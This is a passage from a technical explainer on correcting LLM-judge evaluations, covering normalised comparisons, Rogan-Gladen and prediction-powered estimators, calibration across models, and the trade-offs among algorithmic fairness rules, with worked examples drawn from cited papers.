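A test with obvious errors wouldn't reveal the problem either. When one answer was wrong, the commercial judges still picked the correct one at least 93% of the time in the reported settings. The published figures for each judge (98% for GPT-5.5 and Claude, 93% for DeepSeek) come from a two-step method that Zhao and colleagues developed to avoid unwanted ties, not from the level 4 instructions.

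### Judging normalised answers

In this method, the judge first turns both answers into records with fixed fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the reasoning that links them, any missing support and any unsupported claims. The records leave out source titles, reference marks and formatting. In a second call, the judge compares the records without access to the original answers.

On the pairs with a moderate gap, the five judges picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons and never picked the worse one. A second set of 50 pairs, about financial calculations, gave similar results. On that set, DeepSeek picked the better answer only 46% of the time at level 3, but 100% of the time when the answers were normalised.

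Normalising the answers also removed most of the effect of presentation on rankings. In a small tournament between four systems, two gave equally complete answers, one with citations and one without. GPT-5.5's ordinary verdicts gave them scores of 98 and 67 out of 100. With normalised answers, both scored 83.

Normalising costs five to six times as much as a single call. It may also work partly because the first call does some of the judging. A record that lists "missing support" for only one of the two answers nearly settles the comparison, so if the record omits a real gap or includes a false one, the second call cannot detect the error.

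## Correcting a reported average with a labelled sample

A developer who only needs to report an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are right, can correct that average without changing any individual verdicts. This requires a labelled sample, typically a few dozen to a few hundred items that have both a verdict from the judge and a trusted label.

### Working back from two error rates

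The oldest of these corrections comes from medicine. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect.

Let t again be the base rate, here the share of answers that are correct, and p the judge's marginal, the share of answers it accepts as correct. The formula needs two more numbers:

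- *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
- *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects.

The judge accepts a share Se of the correct answers and a share 1 − Sp of the incorrect ones, so

p = t × Se + (1 − t)(1 − Sp).

Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

t = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The denominator is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

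A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% has a J of 0.6. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones, for a raw score of 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%.

| Correct answers | Raw score | Corrected score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 50% | 200 |
| 750 | 75% | 75% | 150 |
| 900 | 84% | 90% | 120 |

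This judge's raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct and too low when more than 75% are. It therefore understates differences between chatbots. Two that are 40 points apart look only 24 points apart. At 75%, the raw score needs no correction, even though 150 verdicts are wrong.

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labels, which adds uncertainty. With labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the corrected score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, even if the judge assesses a million other answers. Labelling 200 answers drawn at random from the same set, without using a judge, would give a margin of 7 points. On Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues found no judge accurate enough for this correction to beat human labels alone.

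### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different correction called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). It measures how much the judge overstates the average on the labelled sample and subtracts that amount from the judge's average on the other items.

Suppose 100 of 200 labelled answers are correct and the judge accepts 120 of the 200, an overstatement of 10 points. If it accepts 62% of the unlabelled answers, the PPI estimate is 52%. The same calculation can be written as

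estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (share accepted elsewhere − share accepted in the sample),

with λ = 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator also has this form, with λ = 1/J. For the judge in the example, with a very large number of unlabelled answers, the methods compare as follows:

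| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 50.0% | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | 51.3% | 5.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 52.0% | 6.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 53.3% | 8.9 points |

The best λ here is t(1 − t)J / [p(1 − p)]. As J approaches zero, so does this λ, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the average of the labels. The Rogan-Gladen multiplier instead grows without limit, so a poor judge makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate extremely unstable.

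In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this ordering holds generally for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples. PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as any other standard estimator.

They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and about 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per comparison served as labels. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give intervals at most 26 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have reduced the number of labels needed here.

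Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, they saved even less. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than using the labels alone when there are very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15.

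### Fitting a curve to labelled scores

If the judge returns a score instead of a yes or no, a developer can use the labelled sample to convert each score into an expected label. Isotonic calibration does this with a curve that never decreases. Suppose five labelled responses have these scores and labels:

| Judge's score | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
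| Fitted value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The labels fall from 0.5 to 0.3 between the scores 4 and 6, so the method replaces both with their average. Averaging neighbours leaves the total unchanged, so the mean of the fitted values equals the mean of the labels, which is 0.5 here. The developer then applies the fitted curve to the unlabelled responses and averages the results.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the curve has only two values. In the sample of 200, 90 of the 120 accepted answers are correct (75%), as are 10 of the 80 rejected ones (12.5%). If the judge accepts 62% of the other answers, the estimate is 0.62 × 75% + 0.38 × 12.5% = 51.3%, the same as the PPI++ estimate. The best λ is the difference between the two values, 0.625.

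Scores contain more information than verdicts, so this method can be much more precise than Rogan-Gladen. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared the two on 9,999 pairs from Chatbot Arena, using the same number of labels for each method. The margin of error was 1.5 points with the curve and 13.5 points with Rogan-Gladen, although the judge's average J was a moderate 0.41.

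### When the labels come from other items

PPI and the curve lose this advantage if the labelled sample has a different base rate from the items the developer wants to assess. Suppose the developer reuses the 200 labels, half of them "correct", for a new chatbot that gives correct answers 90% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it accepts 84% of the new answers. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 90%. PPI subtracts the old overstatement of 10 points and gives 74%, which is worse than the raw score. The curve gives 65%, because it is based on the old sample, where only 75% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 96% for the new chatbot.

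Landesberg and Narayan saw the same effect when they changed the balance of labels in the calibration sample. In the test data, the first answer was better in about 51% of pairs throughout. When that share was 30% in the calibration sample, the curve's estimate was 14 points too low, and when it was 70%, the estimate was 14 points too high. The bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below one point.

Rogan-Gladen therefore suits labels from an older dataset if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new items. If those rates depend on something like response length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the averages for short and long responses separately and then averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows error rates to vary between kinds of output. If the developer can label a random sample of the new items, PPI++ works without assuming that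 error rates stay the same.

### Net errors and total errors

An unbiased average can rest on many wrong verdicts because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in a total. Let FP be the share of all items that the judge wrongly accepts and FN the share that it wrongly rejects. Then

- error in the raw total = p − t = FP − FN
- share of wrong verdicts = FP + FN.

The corrections estimate the difference between the share of items the judge wrongly accepts and the share it wrongly rejects, then subtract it from the reported average. They don't change how many verdicts are wrong. When half of the answers are correct, the judge in the running example wrongly accepts 15% of all items and wrongly rejects 5%, so its reported average is 10 points too high and 20% of its verdicts are wrong. A perfect correction would remove the 10-point error from the average but leave the same 20% of verdicts wrong.

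This doesn't matter to someone who reports a win rate or the accuracy of a chatbot, because nobody acts on the individual verdicts. It matters a great deal for other uses:

- A developer who keeps only the accepted answers gets 600 answers, of which 150 are incorrect. Knowing that 500 of the original 1,000 are correct doesn't help to find the 150.
- A model trained on the verdicts receives a reward for those 150 incorrect answers and a penalty for 50 correct ones. If the errors follow a pattern, it can learn the pattern.
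- If the answers come from students, 50 of them lose marks for correct work, and the class average is no comfort to them.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied a task where the two kinds of error were especially unequal. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and then had the same models judge all the feedback. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found that 86.5% to 95.4% of it was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

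Such a judge can look good because so little of the feedback is invalid. For example, if 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are invalid, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% accepts 944 pieces. Its estimate of validity is only two points too high, and it is right 91% of the time. But it rejects just 19 of the 75 invalid pieces, along with 37 valid ones, so it is right less often than a judge that accepts everything.

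To correct the totals, Jain and colleagues wrote the equation for p for each combination of feedback model and judge. This gives 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns: a validity rate for each of the 14 models, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each of the 14 judges. Their regression finds the best-fitting values, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show.

| Method | Reported error in points |
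|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing missing or malformed verdicts | 4.8 |
| Reject if at least four judges reject, after repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with labels for five models | 1.2 |

The paper calls the 1.2 points a maximum error, but it is an average over the six labelled models. Calibrating on five models leaves only one for testing, and the researchers averaged the result over the possible choices. The 2.8 points for the voting rule, however, is the largest error among the six. A simple guess that uses no judge also does fairly well. Assuming that each model's feedback is as valid as the average of the other five gives an average error of 2.3 points.

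The regression does not correct individual verdicts. The 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, so no vote among them could have caught it. A teacher who used these judges to screen feedback would pass those mistakes on to students, even if the estimated total were accurate.

### Reusing one correction for several models

The regression assumes that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model it assesses. Developers make the same assumption when they measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for each new model. Fiedler shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

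Suppose the labels come from model B, but the developer applies the resulting correction to model A. With many labels, the bias in A's estimate is

[t(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − t)(Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B,

where t is A's true accuracy. The top line is the change in the share of accepted answers that comes from the judge treating A's answers differently from B's. Dividing by J is necessary to restore real differences to their full size, but it enlarges this false difference by the same factor. With a J of 0.5, a mismatch of 5 points becomes a bias of 10 points, and with a J of 0.1 it becomes 50.

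Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models under evaluation. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. The shared correction used labels from Qwen only, while PPI++ used labels from both models and the same total number of labels. A positive gap means that Gemma 3 is more accurate:

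| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

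In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate, but both judges' raw verdicts favoured Qwen. The shared correction then made Qwen's false lead two to three times as large. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4 points, which would convince most readers that Qwen was far better. This happened mainly because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The bias formula predicts that the correction would underestimate Gemma 3's accuracy by about 46 points. The actual estimate was 24%, while the true accuracy was 77%.

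Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence but did not give precise estimates. With Mistral Large, applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to each model separately gave an interval of −63.5 to +52.8 points for the biology gap. The PPI++ estimate had the right sign but was about ten points too high, and the true value fell just below its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. This would have given a clear warning about the shared correction in biology, but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference included zero. The shared correction in mathematics still produced a confident lead for Qwen, even though the two models were almost equally accurate. A small difference in J therefore doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is reliable, especially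 when the models are close in accuracy.

### Testing the mean error for each system

Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct check for calibration curves. The developer fits a curve f on one system's responses, then labels a small random sample from each new system and calculates

mean error = average of (label − f(score)).

If f is right on average for the new system, the mean error should be close to zero. If it clearly differs from zero, the developer should fit a new curve for that system or refuse to report its average quality.

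They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five systems. The curve came from Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the labels at about 16 times the price. The experiment therefore shows how well a cheap model can predict a more expensive one's scores, not how well either agrees with people.

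The curve passed the test for three of the four new systems. For the unhelpful one, the mean error was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its calibrated scores were much higher than GPT-5's ratings. That system still came last, so the error did not change the ranking. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini also failed when it judged its own code, with a mean error of −0.065.

Calibration mattered more for the reported averages than for the ranking. Raw scores put 91% of system pairs in the right order, and calibration that also accounted for response length raised this to 94%. But none of the 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores contained the average GPT-5 score. Excluding the unhelpful system, about 95% of the intervals did when the scores were calibrated and the method allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve.

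A system can pass the test because the sample is too small to reveal an error. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. If the errors on individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 0.06 with 50 labels and 0.03 with 200. Both margins are too wide to compare systems that differ by one or two points.

Even when the mean error is exactly zero, errors can cancel out between groups, such as long and short responses. Calibration within groups is meant to catch such cases. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a simpler version, which checks the mean error in each of ten score bands. With 200 labels, each band would have only 20, for a margin of about 0.09. And since the curve gives all responses with the same score the same value, the errors on a good response and a bad one in the same band can still cancel out.

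## Requiring equal rates across groups

A developer can also divide the items into groups and require the same rates in each. For example, a judge might have to pass the same share of essays from two schools, or make mistakes equally often on both. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have studied such rules since the early 2010s, mostly for decisions about loans, bail and jobs. Their work is the most developed research on how enforcing a total affects individuals.

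### The main rules

Most of the debate is about four rules. "Good" items here are those that deserve a positive verdict, such as essays that deserve to pass.

| Rule | What has to match across groups | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (or demographic parity) | The share of items accepted | None |
| Equal opportunity | The share of good items accepted | Yes |
| Equalized odds | The share of good items accepted and the share of bad items accepted | Yes |
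| Calibration within groups | In every group, a share p of the items with score p are good | Yes |

Anyone who knows which group each case belongs to can check statistical parity from the verdicts alone. The other three rules compare the verdicts with the truth, so they require labels in every group.

### Accepting the wrong members of a group

Suppose 50 of 100 essays from each of two schools deserve to pass. A judge passes the 50 good essays from the first school and the 50 bad ones from the second. Both schools have a 50% pass rate, so statistical parity holds exactly, but the judge is right on every essay from the first school and wrong on every essay from the second.

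*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes more realistic versions of this failure. A firm that has to interview enough minority candidates can invite unqualified ones, and later cite their poor results to justify discrimination. The failure can also happen without bad intent. If the most talented students in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance, an employer that recruits only from finance could hire equally from both communities and still miss the best people in the first.

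Dwork and colleagues instead propose a rule that similar individuals should be treated similarly. Someone first has to define a distance, from 0 to 1, between any two people for the task at hand. Their probabilities of a positive decision may then differ by no more than that distance. If two essays are 0.1 apart, their chances of passing can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

This rule sometimes produces parity without a quota. The paper proves that the largest gap in pass rates the rule allows between two groups is the Wasserstein distance between them, which is small if the groups contain similar essays. If the groups are very different, forcing parity means treating some dissimilar essays alike or some similar essays differently. But the distance between essays is hard to define, because deciding how similar two essays are in quality is nearly the same task for a judge as grading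 them.

### Using the true labels

Statistical parity also forces errors when the base rates differ. Suppose 60 of 100 essays deserve to pass at school A and 40 of 100 at school B. A perfect judge would violate parity, and any judge that passes equally many essays from both schools must make at least 20 errors.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity to avoid this. A perfect judge satisfies both rules whatever the base rates. The judge that passed all the good essays from one school and none from the other violates both.

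A developer can enforce these rules on an existing score. Equal opportunity needs only a different threshold for each group. Equalized odds usually needs two thresholds per group. Anyone above the higher threshold gets a positive decision, anyone below the lower one gets a negative decision, and cases in between are decided randomly.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate the cost of each rule, with race as the group. Their hypothetical lender makes money on borrowers who have at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

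| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the lender has to predict as poorly for every group as for the group with the least informative scores. This gives the lender a reason to collect better information about that group. Until the lender does so, some decisions about the other groups are less accurate than they could be.

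Even when error rates are measured against the true labels, two schools can have equal rates while the judge fails good essays at random in one school and fails every good essay on a certain topic in the other. Hardt and colleagues also construct two cases in which outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution, so no test based only on these can distinguish them. In one, a score uses a borrower's group directly. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and determines whether people repay. They therefore recommend their rules for finding possible unfairness, not for proving that a system is fair.

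### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants received higher risk scores on average than white defendants. Other analysts replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can normally meet only one of these two standards.

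A short calculation shows why. In one group, let t be the base rate and u the average score of the bad items. Let v be the average amount by which the scores of the good items fall short of 100%. The average score of the whole group is

t(1 − v) + (1 − t)u.

If the scores are calibrated, this average equals t, which simplifies to

t × v = (1 − t) × u.

At school A, where t is 60%, v must be two thirds of u, and at school B, where t is 40%, it must be one and a half times u. The schools can have the same u and the same v only if both are zero, which means that every score is perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) draws the equation as a line for each group, and the lines meet only where u and v are both zero.

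Suppose the bad essays get an average score of 24% at both schools. Calibration then requires the good essays to average 84% at school A but only 64% at school B. A good essay from school B gets a lower score on average than one from school A, even though a given score means the same thing at both schools.

The calculation uses only one consequence of calibration, that the average score in each group is correct. So a developer who only adjusts each school's average score to match its true base rate still has to give up equal error rates, unless the scores are perfect.

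If the base rates are equal, a judge can satisfy all the conditions by giving every item the base rate as its score, although such scores have no resolution. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if scores nearly satisfy all the conditions, either the scores are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a corresponding result for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that at both schools, 80% of the essays that pass are good and 80% of the good essays pass. At school A, 60 of 100 essays are good, and 48 of them pass along with 12 bad ones. At school B, 40 of 100 are good, and 32 of them pass along with 8 bad ones. A bad essay has a 30% chance of passing at school A (12 of 40) but only a 13% chance at school B (8 of 60).

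### Discarding information at random

Pleiss and colleagues found that a calibrated score can often satisfy a weaker rule that equalises only one kind of error across groups. But if nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group, the only way to satisfy the rule is to make the predictions for the other group worse.

Their method randomly selects a share α of that group and replaces each selected score with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and as α increases, the average error changes linearly from its original value to the value it would have if everyone in the group received the base rate.

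In the school example, the average shortfall for good essays is 16% at school A and 36% at school B. If every essay at school A received a score of 60%, the shortfall there would be 40%. To raise it from 16% to 36%, the developer needs

α = (36 − 16) / (40 − 16) = 83%.

Five out of six essays at school A would lose their own scores, and the resolution of the school's scores would fall by five sixths. Equalising one kind of error would also create a 30-point gap in the other, because the average score of bad essays would rise from 24% to 54% at school A but stay at 24% at school B.

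Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method has lower error rates under these conditions. They call the result unsatisfactory, since few people would accept a medical or criminal-justice system that ignored information about randomly chosen individuals. They suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

### Calibrated scores that leave information out

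Someone can also discard information selectively to harm a group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2017) gives an example about bail. Suppose that 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. An algorithm uses prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into groups with a risk of 10%, 20% or 40%, but it ignores this information for white defendants and gives each one a risk of 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated. If a court detains everyone above 30%, it detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

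Lenders can do the reverse and ignore information about the group they want to exclude. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its risk estimates only on an applicant's postal district. If the average applicant in a district would not qualify, nobody there gets a loan, even those who would certainly repay. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

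It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether someone left information out on purpose, because a group's scores can also be similar when the available data are uninformative. Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that any organisation had done this intentionally. But it can happen by accident, for instance if a judge gives every answer on an unfamiliar subject roughly the average score. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) therefore treats the amount of information a predictor has about each group as something to measure alongside calibration.

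### Equal rates with arbitrary decisions

Software that enforces equal rates can make individual predictions depend more on chance, even if nobody deliberately discards information. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained ten versions of a model that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They then applied several established fairness methods to each version and measured how much each person's predictions varied across the versions.

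One dataset contained 50,000 records from ENEM, Brazil's college entrance exam. The models predicted whether a student's humanities score was high or low. The researchers compared White and Asian students with everyone else, and measured unfairness as the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between the two groups. In the models with the best combination of fairness and accuracy, this measure fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

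With two of the methods, the improvement had a larger drawback than these figures show. Scores for the less stable half of the students varied much more between seeds than before, although scores for the other half varied less. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of the students, so the problem depends on the method.

In another student-performance task, the original models mostly agreed with one another. After one of the fairness methods was applied, the predictions were still consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. A student in this 20% could get the opposite prediction from an equally fair and accurate model.

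Long and colleagues use a model with a single cut-off to explain why adding a fairness requirement makes models disagree more. Without the requirement, one cut-off is the most accurate. If the requirement rules out that cut-off, the best remaining choices can be two cut-offs, one on each side of it, that are equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone who falls between the two gets a positive decision from one model and a negative decision from the other.

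In principle, models that all satisfy a rule of equal accuracy across groups can disagree about every person. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 10% of the people in every group, and no two are wrong about the same person. All ten satisfy the rule, yet every person gets a wrong prediction from exactly one of them.

Averaging several models reduced the problem. On ENEM, when each average combined 30 models, even the least stable scores varied no more than those of the original models, and the measured unfairness stayed low. But the researchers could not prove that averaging always preserves fairness.

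Arbitrary decisions can also arise after training. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models fixed and varied how computers did the arithmetic. They did not test any fairness methods, but their results show how little a group statistic can reveal about individuals. When they ran a language model with less precise arithmetic, 41 of about 204,000 decisions changed on one graphics processor and 39 on another. By the paper's measure of overlap, only about 22 decisions changed on both.

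Larger changes in number format and software could alter the result of a fairness audit. With 32-bit numbers, Mistral Small 3.2 failed an audit for statistical parity between men and women, with a gap of 5.7 points against a limit of 5. With a common 8-bit setup, the gap was 4.2 points and the model passed. But the 8-bit version gave positive decisions to 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu selected the same number of people with both versions, the 8-bit version failed too. They do not consider the 8-bit version fairer. The gaps were also close enough to the limit that sampling error could explain the different results.

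### A judge that favours its own model family

The same arguments apply when a judge compares answers from its own model family with answers from a rival. Suppose it picks its own family's answer in 70 of 100 pairs. A developer who suspects favouritism might adjust the judge until each family wins half of the pairs. If its own family's answer is actually better in 60 pairs, the adjusted judge must wrongly reject that answer in at least 10 of them.

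In this setting, equalized odds means that the better answer has the same chance of winning whichever family wrote it. The following four judges are all right on 80 of the 100 pairs:

| Wins for the judge's family | Correct verdicts when its answer is better | Correct verdicts when the rival's answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 55 of 60 (92%) | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| 60 | 50 of 60 (83%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
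| 56 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| 50 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |

Only the judge with 56 wins treats both families equally. The judge with 50 wins is biased against its own family, although its total looks neutral. The judge with 60 wins has the right total but still favours its own family. Correct totals and equal error rates conflict here again, because a judge that errs equally often in both directions pulls the share of wins towards 50%. A judge can reach the true 60% only by favouring the stronger family.

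A developer therefore can't recognise favouritism from the total alone. If the family's answers were really better in 70 pairs, all 70 wins might be deserved. To find out, the developer has to compare the rates in the last two columns, using labels for a sample of these pairs. With 100 labelled pairs, the margin of error for the difference is about 16 points. A sample of that size would be enough to detect the 29-point difference for the first judge, but not the 8-point difference for the second.

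### Correcting each group by its own average

Developers without labels can apply Batch Calibration to each group separately, subtracting the group's average log-odds from each item's log-odds. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, tested this on six small open models. In one task, the models decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the groups were men and women.

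The researchers first trained the models on data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. A model that learns this pattern perfectly adds about 2.9 to the log-odds of "paralegal" for a woman and subtracts 2.9 for a man. Subtracting each group's average removes this shift. As with a single batch average, it also removes any real difference between the shares of men and women in the test data who are paralegals.

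Matton and colleagues tested the models on 582 biographies with three gender patterns. The results below are the probability that a randomly chosen paralegal gets a higher "paralegal" score than a randomly chosen attorney, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows an alternative in which another model rewrites each biography for the other gender and the researchers average the two predictions.

| Models | Paralegals among men / women | No correction | Group averages subtracted | Both versions averaged |
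|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 5% / 95% | 0.988 | 0.652 | 0.912 |
| Trained on the biased data | 50% / 50% | 0.747 | 0.890 | 0.913 |
| Trained on the biased data | 95% / 5% | 0.271 | 0.550 | 0.913 |
| No extra training | 5% / 95% | 0.814 | 0.568 | 0.792 |
| No extra training | 50% / 50% | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| No extra training | 95% / 5% | 0.762 | 0.564 | 0.792 |

Subtracting group averages greatly improved the models trained on biased data when base rates were equal, but left them not far above chance when base rates were unequal. It even removed useful information when the training pattern had reversed, although these models were so biased to begin with that their results still improved.

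The models without extra training had little gender bias to remove. Subtracting group averages barely affected them when base rates were equal and hurt them considerably when base rates differed. In the last row, subtraction lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 61.5%, while averaging both versions raised it to 69.2%.

Like averaging over both display orders, averaging both versions needs no assumption about base rates. For a judge that favours its own family, however, the developer would need to make an answer look like another model's without changing its quality, which is much harder than changing names and pronouns. Subtracting the average for pairs that involve the judge's family is easy, but it pushes the family's win rate towards 50%, whether or not its answers are better.

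### When the labels are biased

These objections to statistical parity assume that the labels are right. Suppose instead that two schools each submit 100 essays and 50 from each school deserve to pass, but human raters fail 20 of the good essays from the second school for containing dialect. The base rates according to the labels are then 50% and 30%.

A judge that reproduces these labels satisfies equalized odds and calibration within groups, and its measured accuracy is 100%. Only statistical parity shows a difference between the schools, because it does not use the labels. If the developer corrected the 20 unfair verdicts, measured accuracy at the second school would fall to 80%, even though every verdict there would then be right.

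Hardt and colleagues warn that the outcomes used as labels may be unreliable or biased. In criminal justice, for instance, the label is often a future arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, a risk score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often that group commits crimes.

The case for parity then depends on an assumption that *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) calls "we're all equal". The biased labels cannot confirm this assumption, so support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as a second group of raters or knowledge of how the bias arose. Dwork and colleagues describe one such argument for affirmative action. If unequal access to resources has kept some people from developing their potential, it may be fairer to compare the strongest members of one group with the strongest members of the other than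 to compare people with the same measured ability.

Dwork and colleagues combine parity between groups with similar treatment of similar people within each group, to prevent a decision-maker from choosing the wrong members of a group. This works if the ranking within each group is sound. If the raters had marked down every essay from the second school by the same amount, passing its top 50 would select exactly the right ones. But if they marked down only the 20 good essays in dialect, so that those rank below the bad essays, passing the top 50 would add 20 bad essays instead, and correct verdicts at that school would fall from 80 to 60.

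## Calibrating a judge within many groups at once

A correct total in each of many small groups limits a judge's errors more than a single correct total does. In the extreme case, each group contains one item, so its total is that item's label. For larger groups, what we can infer about individual items from a total depends on how mixed the groups are and how the items were grouped.

### Learning from group totals

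Machine-learning researchers study this problem as *learning from label proportions*. The training items come in groups, and the developer knows the share of positive labels in each group but none of the individual labels. For example, a leaderboard might publish how often people preferred one chatbot's answers on each topic without releasing the votes. The developer looks for a classifier whose predicted share in each group matches the published one.

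Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014), in *On Learning from Label Proportions*, examine when such a classifier is also right about individual items. They first prove that a classifier that matches the shares in enough training groups will also come close in new groups. The number of groups required grows only with the logarithm of the group size. They then turn the error in the shares into a limit on the error in the labels. If at least a share 1 − η of a group's items have the same label, and the predicted share is within ε of the true one, then

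accuracy in the group ≥ 1 − 2η − ε.

The lower limit on accuracy for two-option verdicts, |t + p − 1|, also applies within a single group. If the first answer is better in 95% of a group's pairs and the judge's total is within two percentage points of that, the judge must be right on at least 88% of the pairs. Yu and colleagues note that when every group is split evenly, a classifier can match all the shares exactly and still be wrong about every item.

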